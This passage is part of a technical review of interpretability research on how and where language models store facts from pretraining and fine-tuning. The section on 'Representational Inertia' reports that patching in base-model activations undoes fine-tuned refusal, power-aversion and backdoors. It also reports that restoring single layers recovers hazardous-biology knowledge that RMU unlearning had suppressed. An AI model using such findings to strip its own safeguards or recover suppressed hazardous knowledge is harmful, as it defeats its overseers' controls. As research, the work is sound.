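Extra training time is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Zhang and colleagues tried up to 20 passes over the data for every method and kept the best setting. But they chose that setting by multiple-choice score, so the multiple-choice scores are somewhat higher than they would be on fresh questions. The scores were still far below those from indirect texts.

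These results date from 2024, and nobody appears to have directly replicated the layer resets. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) makes the results harder to interpret. It followed facts across a model's training checkpoints and tested whether a fact the model could retrieve for one task, such as an open question, was also available for other tasks it could already do, such as multiple choice. In 47.9% of fact–task pairs, the fact had not become available by the expected checkpoint. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. A gap between simple questions and multiple choice is therefore not limited to facts taught in a short fine-tuning run.

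Research on image classifiers is another reason to be careful about assigning shortcuts to particular layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on images with a misleading cue and found that no single block of layers accounted for the shortcut. The classifiers learned the cue in some layers and forgot the relevant features in others, with the last layer playing a major role in the forgetting.

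### Extraction before enrichment

The layer resets test a model only after training has ended. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5) through continued pretraining on 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people. Four-fifths of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with made-up details. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times.

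At successive checkpoints, Ou and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes prompts such as "[name] works for the company of". A circuit is the set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They treated the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such edges, too many to patch one at a time at every checkpoint, so they estimated the effect of patching each edge. For an edge e from component u to component v, the score is

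S(e) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂zᵥ, with k running from 1 to m

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the normal prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on a prompt about someone else. Patching would change the signal from u by the difference between them. The derivative measures how sensitive the loss L is to a small change at v. L is the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one. Sensitivity can vary between the two prompts, so the method averages it over m = 5 blends of their token vectors. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the two people and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

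The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and includes enough of them to achieve over 70% of the full model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, this took 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total.

To see whether a few edges came to dominate, they turned the sizes of the scores into shares and computed the circuit's entropy:

P(e) = |S(e)| / Σ |S(e′)|, summing over all edges e′ in the circuit

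H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

In a circuit of four equally important edges, H is log 4, or about 1.39. If one edge has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, H drops to about 0.17.

Entropy fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models, where an epoch is one pass over the data. Ou and colleagues call this change a phase shift from forming a circuit to optimising it.

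Ou and colleagues also sorted attention heads by the source of their contribution to the answer. A "mover head" gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and a "relation head" does the reverse. Before the phase shift in the two GPT-2 models, mover heads increased from almost none and relation heads declined, mainly in the middle and deep layers. Afterwards, the mix of heads was stable but performance improved rapidly. They conclude that the middle and deep layers first learn to extract attributes from the subject, and that the lower layers then enrich the information available to extract.

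Another experiment on GPT-2 Small supports the importance of the phase shift. Researchers ran the model at each checkpoint using only the connections in a circuit from another point in training. During the later phase, circuits from after the shift performed 54% better on average than circuits from before it.

The evidence for extraction is stronger than the evidence for later enrichment. Ou and colleagues infer enrichment because performance kept rising while the circuit's structure stayed stable. They also found that the answer began to appear in the last position's vector by the middle-to-late layers only after the shift. Richer subject vectors would explain both observations, but so would improvement in the existing heads. The rise in mover heads is also ambiguous. At the start, the model has no information about an invented person, so a head that can already move attributes has none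 to move and wouldn't count as a mover head.

If fine-tuning does change the later layers first, where a fine-tuned fact appears to be stored depends partly on when training stops. A short run might leave most of the useful change in the later layers, while a longer one would give the lower layers time to change too.

### The order in pretraining

Models trained from scratch seem to follow a similar order. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. Their default model had eight layers and 44 million parameters. To measure knowledge of the person rather than memory of a sentence, they tested each person's facts in wordings that the model had not seen for that person.

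Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned which birthplaces, universities and employers were common overall. Progress then stalled for a time roughly proportional to the number of people in the data. The models learned who was born where only after this plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that attention was learning to link the answer to the name during the plateau. Suppose the text says that James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai, and the model predicts the wrong city. The error has to travel back through attention to the name before the MLPs there can learn anything about him. Until attention connects the two positions, it spreads the error over irrelevant words.

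To test this, they trained one model and saved its attention patterns, meaning how much each position attended to each of the others, at various stages of training. They trained new models from scratch that had to use these saved patterns. Models that used patterns from after the plateau had no plateau themselves. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because they concentrated attention on words such as "native" rather than on the name.

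This is good evidence that attention can delay the learning of facts, and it gives a reason for Ou and colleagues' finding that extraction comes first. But it comes from a small model trained only on biographies.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied a more realistic case, OLMo-7B, using 40 snapshots from its pretraining and the finished model. They traced which attention heads and MLPs contributed to the output for 160 facts, such as Canada's capital. They then labelled each component by how widely it was used, from general components, active across whole sentences, to those that mattered only for the answer to a particular fact.

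| Attention heads in OLMo-7B | First snapshot | End of the period studied |
|---|---:|---:|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to answers for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

The model relied mostly on general heads at first and added specialised ones later. Which heads were specialised also kept changing. Of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last intermediate snapshot or the finished model, only about a fifth were fact-specific in both, although most of the training took place between those two points. All 32 MLPs contributed throughout, and most kept a general role, but several switched to serving particular relations around when accuracy passed 80%.

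Hakimi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the apparent stability of MLPs compared with attention. They treated each layer's MLP as one unit, so thousands of neurons could have changed what they stored without changing the unit's label. They also used a much higher threshold for MLPs. Their results are consistent with specialised retrieval developing gradually, but can't show whether extraction or enrichment came first.

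A model that starts fine-tuning has already built attention patterns for recalling facts, so it may not need to build them again. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on biographies of new people. The attention patterns changed very little, but performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. A network with a single MLP and no attention behaved similarly on a simpler memory task, so they concluded that fine-tuning mainly altered the associations stored in the MLPs.

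This seems to conflict with the findings of Ou and colleagues, whose models developed new mover heads during continued pretraining. The training texts may explain the difference. Zucchet and colleagues' models had trained only on biographies of this kind, so their attention patterns already suited biographies of new people. GPT-2 had trained on ordinary web text and may have had to adapt to the new format as well as learn the facts.

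Attention patterns can also stay stable while the weights of the attention layers change. Changes to the output matrix, which Nief and colleagues found important for recall at the last position, can alter what a head writes without altering where it attends.

### Training only the MLPs or only attention

Another way to compare components is to train only one of them. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, did this with LoRA on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for each of 20 long stories and 20 patient records, using questions and answers generated from that document. They then tested the model on other questions about the same document, in some tests without giving it the text.

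They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model couldn't see the document, the scores they give for two of the configurations were:

| Weights with adapters | Stories | Patient records |
|---|---:|---:|
| MLPs only | 0.207 | 0.231 |
| MLPs and attention | 0.208 | 0.221 |

Adding adapters to attention as well as the MLPs made almost no difference. Adapters on attention alone consistently did worst, trailing the MLP-only ones by 0.02 to 0.09. Zuo and colleagues see this as a sign that the adapters work mainly as factual memory in the MLPs.

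The sizes of the adapters may explain part of the gap. An MLP's matrices are larger than attention's, so if Zuo and colleagues used the same rank for both, the MLP adapters in Llama 3.1 8B had about twice as many trainable parameters. A fair test of which component stores facts better would give both the same number. In some cases the attention-only adapters weren't far behind, so attention can evidently learn some facts when only its weights are trained.

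Nichani and colleagues proved that either attention or an MLP can recall facts in a one-layer transformer. *Position* (2025) builds on this proof and argues that a low-rank change to the MLP is enough to alter individual facts. In practice, researchers often train attention alone. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), for instance, inserts each new fact with adapters on only the query and value matrices.

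Fine-tuning only the attention weights can look like an update to the MLPs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) trained adapters on the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on the output of each attention part and each MLP and measured how much the predictions shifted. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the effect, though their weights hadn't changed, because they respond to the altered attention output that reaches them through the residual stream. The four datasets covered dialogue, code and two languages, so the result isn't specific to facts. But a researcher who patched vectors in such a model and looked for the largest effect could easily conclude that fine-tuning had stored something in the MLPs.

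### The missing matched comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training stage. No published study appears to teach the same new facts in both stages and compare which layers hold them.

Zucchet and colleagues come closest. They used the same kind of biographies in both stages, but the people were different, and the model learned about the new people after it had already memorized many others. They also didn't test which layers held the two sets of facts. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods that store facts equally well, but both are forms of fine-tuning. The controlled experiments in *Facts in Stats* cover only pretraining, although the paper notes that the same framework could be used to study fine-tuning.

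Existing methods allow a matched comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Rewriting History*, adding pretraining documents in which a fact's two entities occur together raised accuracy on the chosen facts and barely affected the others. Researchers could add the Andoria texts to pretraining in the same way, and separately fine-tune the original model after pretraining on the same texts with the same number of repetitions. The fine-tuned model would then need a comparable amount of further training on ordinary text, because the model that saw the texts during pretraining would have had time to forget them.

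Layer resets would be harder to interpret for facts learned in pretraining. As training continued, the weights of two otherwise identical models, one trained with the Andoria texts and one without, would diverge in ways unrelated to Andoria. Inserting the texts late in pretraining would limit this divergence but make the pretraining condition more like fine-tuning.

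## How many pathways carry a fact

A model may still complete "The capital of France is" correctly after a researcher disables one of its attention heads. One possible reason is redundant storage, in which two separate sets of weights contain the fact and either is enough. Another is redundant readout, in which the model stores the fact once but several components can turn it into an answer. A third is repair after damage, in which a later component that normally does little contributes more because the head is gone.

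Fine-tuned facts are commonly called shortcuts, which suggests that each one depends on a few circuits, while pretrained facts are stored redundantly across many. There is plenty of evidence that many components take part in recalling a pretrained fact, but much of it doesn't show that the model stores the fact redundantly.

### Adding up weak contributions

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They measured each component's contribution by converting its output into logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. They also split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from.

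"Summing Up the Facts" identifies four kinds of contribution at the last position of a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Subject heads" attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this whatever the question is, so they also raise "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". "Relation heads" attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. "Mixed heads" do both. MLPs also raise the scores of many possible answers to the question, without favouring the right one.

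Here is a small example with invented logits, leaving out the mixed heads:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. If these were the only three tokens, "Italy" would have a probability of 69%. With the subject heads alone, the top answer would be "Rome". With the relation heads alone, "Italy" and "Spain" would be tied, and with the MLPs alone, the top answer would be "Spain". Removing the subject heads from the full sum makes "Spain" the top answer, and removing the relation heads makes it "Rome". Without the MLPs, "Italy" is still the top answer, with a probability of 57%.

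The model in this example has several pathways but no backups, because no row can replace another. Chughtai and colleagues build this into their definition of additive recall by requiring the contributions to differ in kind, so two identical components that both raise the score for "Italy" wouldn't count. Their experiments measure what each component contributes to the readout in an intact model. They used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

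Fine-tuned facts probably get some of the same help. The base model already predicts a name after "starred in a movie with", so fine-tuning only has to make "Annette" more likely than other names. If so, a new fact could have many contributors as soon as the model learns it.

### Layers that respond to damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured in two ways how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model matters on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and recompute all later layers.

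For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because later layers lose an input they might have needed. In one example, after the researchers removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less.

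Removing a layer lowers the answer's logit by D − C, where D is the layer's direct effect and C is the compensation from everything after it. In the middle layers, C was about 70% of D, so removing a layer that had contributed 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

That 70% includes the MLPs' weaker suppression of the answer as well as the work of backup heads. The weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the compensation at layer 23 of 32, and it is not a second copy of the fact. A more active attention layer may not be one either, because it may read the same enriched subject vector as the layer it replaces. The experiment measures repair after damage and would give the same result regardless of how many copies of the fact the model stored.

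McGrath and colleagues also point out that an ablation can look harmless because a later component normally erases whatever the ablated one adds. Suppose an early component outputs x and a later one responds with f, so the result is y = x + f. If f always equals −x, y is zero with or without the early component. If f is normally zero but supplies the missing amount when x changes, the later component repairs the damage. Removing the early component has no effect on y in either case, but only the model that repairs the damage has a backup.

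Partial erasure is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average was about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer tended to add something in the same direction as the missing contribution, though they caution that this may be a separate repair mechanism.

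The next layer would therefore have erased some of what an ablation removes anyway. But this can't explain why recall in GPT-2 XL survives so many interventions, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the effect. Patrawala and colleagues also used general text, so they didn't measure how much of a fact the next layer erases.

The OLMo models developed the correction between layers during pretraining. A fact learned later has to pass through the same layers, so the same correction may help preserve it when some of them are damaged, though neither paper tested this.

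### Different neurons for different questions

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) makes the most direct claim of redundant storage, reporting that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact. At least one set has to be active for the model to get the fact right. Each set may also help store other facts, so the sets are not purely backups.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, asked whether a fact keeps the same knowledge neurons when the wording changes. They located the neurons separately for each wording and calculated

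consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

For example, if three wordings of a fact gave the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only neuron 3 of the eight neurons would appear twice, so the consistency would be 1/8. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. The facts that were inconsistent under all three methods of finding the neurons made up 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had an average score below 0.2.

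They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

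When an erasure succeeded, the neurons for other wordings did not preserve the answer, as interchangeable copies of the fact would have. This is evidence against redundant storage, with a copy for each wording. The neurons may also have more to do with processing a particular sentence than with storing the fact. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing the strongest attention scores reduced the activity of the current wording's neurons and hardly affected those of other wordings. They conclude that attention selects which neurons the model uses. Given the low score of 0.34, much of each fact may also have been stored somewhere the method didn't cover.

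*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found a similar separation between tasks, such as open questions and multiple choice. The study searched for small sets of attention heads and neurons that the model needed to recall one fact in one task. In OLMo 2 7B, disabling such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy on the chosen task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8%.

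These sets of parameters don't substitute for each other when the model answers directly, but they may when it reasons in writing first. On facts about which country a landmark is in, disabling a task's own set reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% on direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning. Disabling another task's set reduced accuracy more with reasoning than without. When it reasons in writing, the model seems to reach the fact through parameters that it otherwise uses for different tasks. Testing only direct answers would not reveal this form of redundant storage.

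Nothing here shows that redundancy grows with the amount of training. Chen and colleagues speculate that the facts a model has mastered best are the ones with consistent neurons, in which case a well-learned fact would depend on fewer neurons across its wordings. Ou and colleagues' finding that circuit entropy falls as a model learns new facts doesn't support this idea, because entropy doesn't measure redundancy. Four equally important edges have the same entropy whether any one of them is enough to carry the fact or all four are needed.

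### Putting base activations into a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning creates only a few fragile circuits, its effects should be easy to undo. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested how far this holds for behaviours. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after layer l with the base model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers produce the output. Because they did this at every position, including generated tokens, it is equivalent to giving layers 1 to l their base weights, as Zhang and colleagues did when they reset layers from the bottom up.

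The models often went back to behaving like their base versions, even with many fine-tuned layers still running. Sharma and Trivedi call this representational inertia. Refusal of harmful requests fell halfway to the base model's rate at about 31% of the way up Llama 2 7B, but not until about 88% in a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tülu 3. Stitching also weakened or removed these effects of fine-tuning:

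- declining offers of power
- better answers on tests of truthfulness and common sense
- broad misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice
- backdoors, which are trained responses to a hidden trigger

Stitching left refusal in Llama 2 at 28%, while random noise of the same size at the same layer left it at 98%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the reversal.

A reversal at layer l shows that the layers above it can't produce the behaviour from the base model's vectors, so they contain no complete, independent copy of it. The behaviour may still be spread across several of the layers below. Restoring the base weights in up to four adjacent layers of Llama 2 left refusal at 94% or higher, wherever those layers were. Restoring eight, starting at layer 3, lowered it to 33%. In Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu 3, restoring eight layers didn't remove refusal, whichever group was chosen.

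Another change made by fine-tuning was much more fragile. The unlearning method RMU retrains three layers of a model so that it gets questions about hazardous biology wrong. This lowered accuracy from 65% to 30%, but restoring any one of the three layers to its original weights brought accuracy back to between 47% and 63%. Changes learned in fine-tuning can therefore differ in how redundant they are.

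The training method can strongly affect the result. When Sharma and Trivedi used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B to refuse, stitching reversed the behaviour at layers 12 to 20. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, stitching reversed it only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all. Many experiments on fine-tuned facts use LoRA, so they may make those facts look more fragile than full fine-tuning would.

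Sharma and Trivedi did not test newly taught facts. The medical models had learned to give bad advice, but the researchers graded the quality of the advice, not the recall of particular claims. The unlearning experiments do involve facts, but they are pretrained facts that later training suppressed. Stitching in the original model's vectors after layer 6 raised the RMU model's accuracy to 63%, nearly the original level.

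In a control, the original model saw the same question with the options in a different order, and the stitched model usually chose the letter that was correct for the original model's version. The transplanted vectors therefore already contained the answer, so the earlier result isn't evidence of a surviving copy. Removing one direction, computed from the RMU model alone, raised that model's accuracy from 31% to 49%, which is better evidence that some knowledge survived.

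For new facts, the closest comparable evidence is still the layer resets on Andoria and Copperton, which suggest that the upper layers alone did not store enough for the model to produce the facts.

### A test that would compare them

No published study appears to count the pathways of pretrained and fine-tuned facts with the same measure, so the claim that pretrained facts are more redundant rests on comparing different experiments. Grafting everything except two token positions gives near-zero recall of the film facts, which suggests that few pathways carry them, but each of those positions involves every layer of the model. Editing works at many layers, but this shows where a model could store a fact, not how many copies it has. Some evidence also counts against the claim that pretrained facts are more redundant. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* cites earlier work which found that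 models store fine-tuned facts redundantly across layers to support different multi-step questions.

A fair test would use one fine-tuned model and choose old and new facts that it recalls equally well. For any two sets of components A and B, it would measure how much of the correct answer's lead over its closest rival disappears when the researcher disables A, B, or both. Call these losses L(A), L(B) and L(A, B). The quantity to compare is

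I = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

Suppose the lead is 4 logits and disappears entirely when both sets are gone:

| Relation between A and B | L(A) | L(B) | L(A, B) | I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Their contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

A positive value would show redundancy but not which kind. The researcher could isolate repair by repeating each removal while holding the outputs of all other components at their normal values. Any loss that appears only under this condition is loss the model would otherwise have repaired. The researcher could separate storage from readout by checking other facts with the same relation. Disabling a head that reads out the capital of any country should impair recall of many capitals, while disabling the weights that store Copperton as Andoria's capital should impair recall of only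 that one.

The sets could come from the search method in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. The paper suggests finding one set that is necessary and sufficient for a fact, excluding it, and searching for another. The number of rounds before the search fails would give a rough count of pathways. A flexible search might also pick up dormant pathways. Running the same search for Copperton on the base model, which has never seen the name, would show how often that happens.

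## Why recall depends on how the question is worded

A model that learned Andoria's capital from the sentence "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" may complete "The capital of Andoria is" correctly but fail to complete "- Capital of Andoria:". Its weights are the same for both prompts, so it still has the fact when it fails. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, produced this kind of failure in small models and traced much of it to a single vector.

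### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a fact and its wording together, so a failure on new wording might only mean that the model learned the fact weakly. Jang and colleagues separated the two by training in two stages. Most of their experiments trained Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, on made-up countries and capitals, with 1,000 facts for each stage.

In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and a command ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text about the other 1,000 facts, all written as statements. Each new fact appeared about 11 times.

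Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts with eight prompts. Only the first prompt below had appeared in training. The numbers are the share of capitals the model got right, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---:|---:|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
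| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |

The two copies learned the new facts about equally well, judging by the first row and the probability they assigned to the right answer. The gap on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", must therefore come from the first stage, when neither copy had seen any of these countries. The statement-only copy still scored 0.000 after four times as much second-stage training.

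The first stage didn't need to teach correct capitals. Accuracy on the list prompt still reached 0.639 when that stage paired every country with another country's capital, and 0.900 when it covered currencies instead. The model mostly carried over a way of answering, and a fairly narrow one, since the five-form copy still did badly on "X's capital is".

Recall depended most on the end of the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested the statement-only copy on sixteen prompts and counted how many of each prompt's final tokens matched the training sentence. Average accuracy was 0.02 for prompts with one matching token, 0.42 for two, 0.59 for three and 0.97 for four. Accuracy was 0.891 for "The capital in X is" and 0.039 for "X's capital is", though the two mean the same thing. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt made little difference.

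Pretraining can supply some of this flexibility. After statement-only training, Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list prompt, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.048. Larger models may show a smaller gap, but Jang and colleagues tested none above 1.5 billion parameters.

### The vector just before the answer

Jang and colleagues call the residual-stream vector at the last position the context state. They ran the statement-only copy on the list prompt and, at layer 4, replaced this vector with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector at the last token of the country's name. Putting the list prompt's context state into the statement prompt cut accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

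The patch can't have worked by copying the answer itself, which is the usual concern with patching at the last position, because a context state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (0.951). So did states from prompts about a currency (0.946) or a population (0.928). The model still named the capital of the country in its own prompt, so attention must have brought over the information about that country in later layers.

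The failed swap at the country's name is harder to interpret. The vector there may be good enough under both prompts, in which case swapping it would change nothing, so the fact could still be stored at the subject position. "Copperton" could come from an enriched subject vector or from recall at the last position, and either pathway might need a suitable context state.

Part of the effect also comes from the two prompts ending in different tokens. Replacing the vector before the first layer amounts to replacing the colon with "is". At layer 4, even a state from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, raised accuracy to 0.734. At layer 6, that state gave an accuracy of only 0.018, while one from a prompt about another country still gave 0.701. By then, the useful state apparently depended on the prompt mentioning a country, but not on which one.

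Much of the difference lies along a single direction:

u = mean h("The value of X is") − mean h("The value of X:")

Here h is the context state, and the mean is taken over countries. The word "value" stands in for the relation, so u contains nothing specific to capitals. Adding a multiple of u to h raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921 on the list prompt and from 0.024 to 0.983 on "The capital of X:". A direction built in a model trained on people's birth years worked nearly as well for capitals (0.910), and the direction from the capitals model worked nearly as well for birth years.

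This direction mattered more in Pythia-410M than in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing it from the full difference between the statement and list states left accuracy at 0.010 in Pythia and 0.944 in Qwen, so Qwen seems to have other ways of supporting the list prompt.

### Shifting the vector only during training

The context state also affects what the model learns. Starting again from the statement-only copy, Jang and colleagues ran the second stage on the same sentences, but at layer 4 they added a shift to the vector just before each capital:

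d = mean h(another form) − mean h(statement)

They computed the shift from first-stage facts and varied the form from line to line, using the list, the label, the question or no shift. After training, they stopped shifting the vector and tested the model with "The capital of X:", a prompt they had not used to compute d.

| Shift during training | Pythia-410M, capitals | Pythia-410M, birth years | Pythia-1.4B, capitals | Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals |
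|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.024 | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.482 |
| Random | 0.100 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.722 |
| Towards another form | 0.943 | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.993 |

Accuracy on the original statements stayed above 0.99 in every case. In Pythia-410M, the shift also outperformed rewriting 5% of the new facts in all five forms, which scored 0.718.

A plausible explanation is that training ties the answer to the vector present when the model has to produce it. If that vector always reflects "of X is", the weight change only has to work for that wording. Varying the vector during training favours a change that works for a wider range of vectors. Qwen's gain from random shifts fits this explanation, although the shift towards another form helped considerably more. Jang and colleagues didn't examine which weights changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about which layers hold the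 fact.

This dependence on wording complicates the layer resets and grafts, which measure storage by whether the model answers certain prompts. A reset could leave the fact intact and remove only the model's ability to retrieve it from those prompts. Neuron-based localization has a similar weakness, since the neurons Chen and colleagues located often changed with the wording.

### How varied text ties a fact to a name

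Wording can also determine the token position at which a fact becomes available. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

A 124-million-parameter model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

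Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. They fed the models biographies and tried to predict each attribute from the last layer's vector at several points in the text. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to recite the biography but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name.

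When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Probes on the name alone gave similar results, and their accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. In the unvaried data, birth dates were an exception. They always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about them correctly.

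All of these models were trained on the facts in pretraining, so the difference between them came from how varied that exposure was, not from the training stage. Variety could matter in the same way for fine-tuned facts. If a fine-tuned fact seems to be a fragile shortcut, the way its training text was written may be the reason. However, the probes show only where information is present in the vectors, not which layers' weights put it there.

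Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with the Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B architectures. When trained on one biography per person, Pythia got the first token of an attribute right 95.8% of the time on its training texts and 15.4% of the time on new biographies of the same people. With five biographies each, the figures were 95.4% and 94.7%.

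They explain the effect with a one-layer model. Let z be the attention on a token and y the vector of scores by which that token supports each possible answer, so that the token contributes zy to the output. If g is the error signal and η_z and η_y are learning rates, training changes z at the rate η_z(g · y) and y at the rate η_y z g. It follows that

z²/η_z − ‖y‖²/η_y

stays constant. As a token comes to support particular answers more strongly, attention to it grows as well. A token that appears with many different answers favours none of them and gains little. On this account, varied biographies spread each stock phrase over more answers, so attention shifts from the phrase to the name.

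A model can learn to recall a fact from a single text if it sees other facts worded in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their texts hadn't changed. Jang and colleagues' first stage helped in much the same way, by using other facts to teach the model a form of retrieval. Ordinary pretraining presumably gives large models plenty of this training before fine-tuning.

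### Making memorized facts reachable, and losing them again

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning often comes too late to help with facts memorized from unvaried text. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found a case where it did help. They made pretrained models memorize invented facts through a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". They then briefly fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of those facts.

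In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized 100 facts about authors in 20 passes. Fine-tuning it on 50 of them, with a single question wording, then brought accuracy on new wordings to 0.98. Fine-tuning on just one fact brought it to 0.76. More memorization passes helped. After only three, fine-tuning on 50 facts brought accuracy to just 0.35.

The two results are probably compatible. In Wu and colleagues' data, only a token with a fixed meaning separated the name from the answer, so the model had to link the answer to the name. In the unvaried biographies, most attributes followed other attributes, which the model could use as cues instead of the name. Wu and colleagues also started from models that had already learned how questions work.

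Later training can also make a fact unreachable. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). The model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when it was trained on a repeated statement of each fact, compared with 46% when it was trained on varied examples of each.

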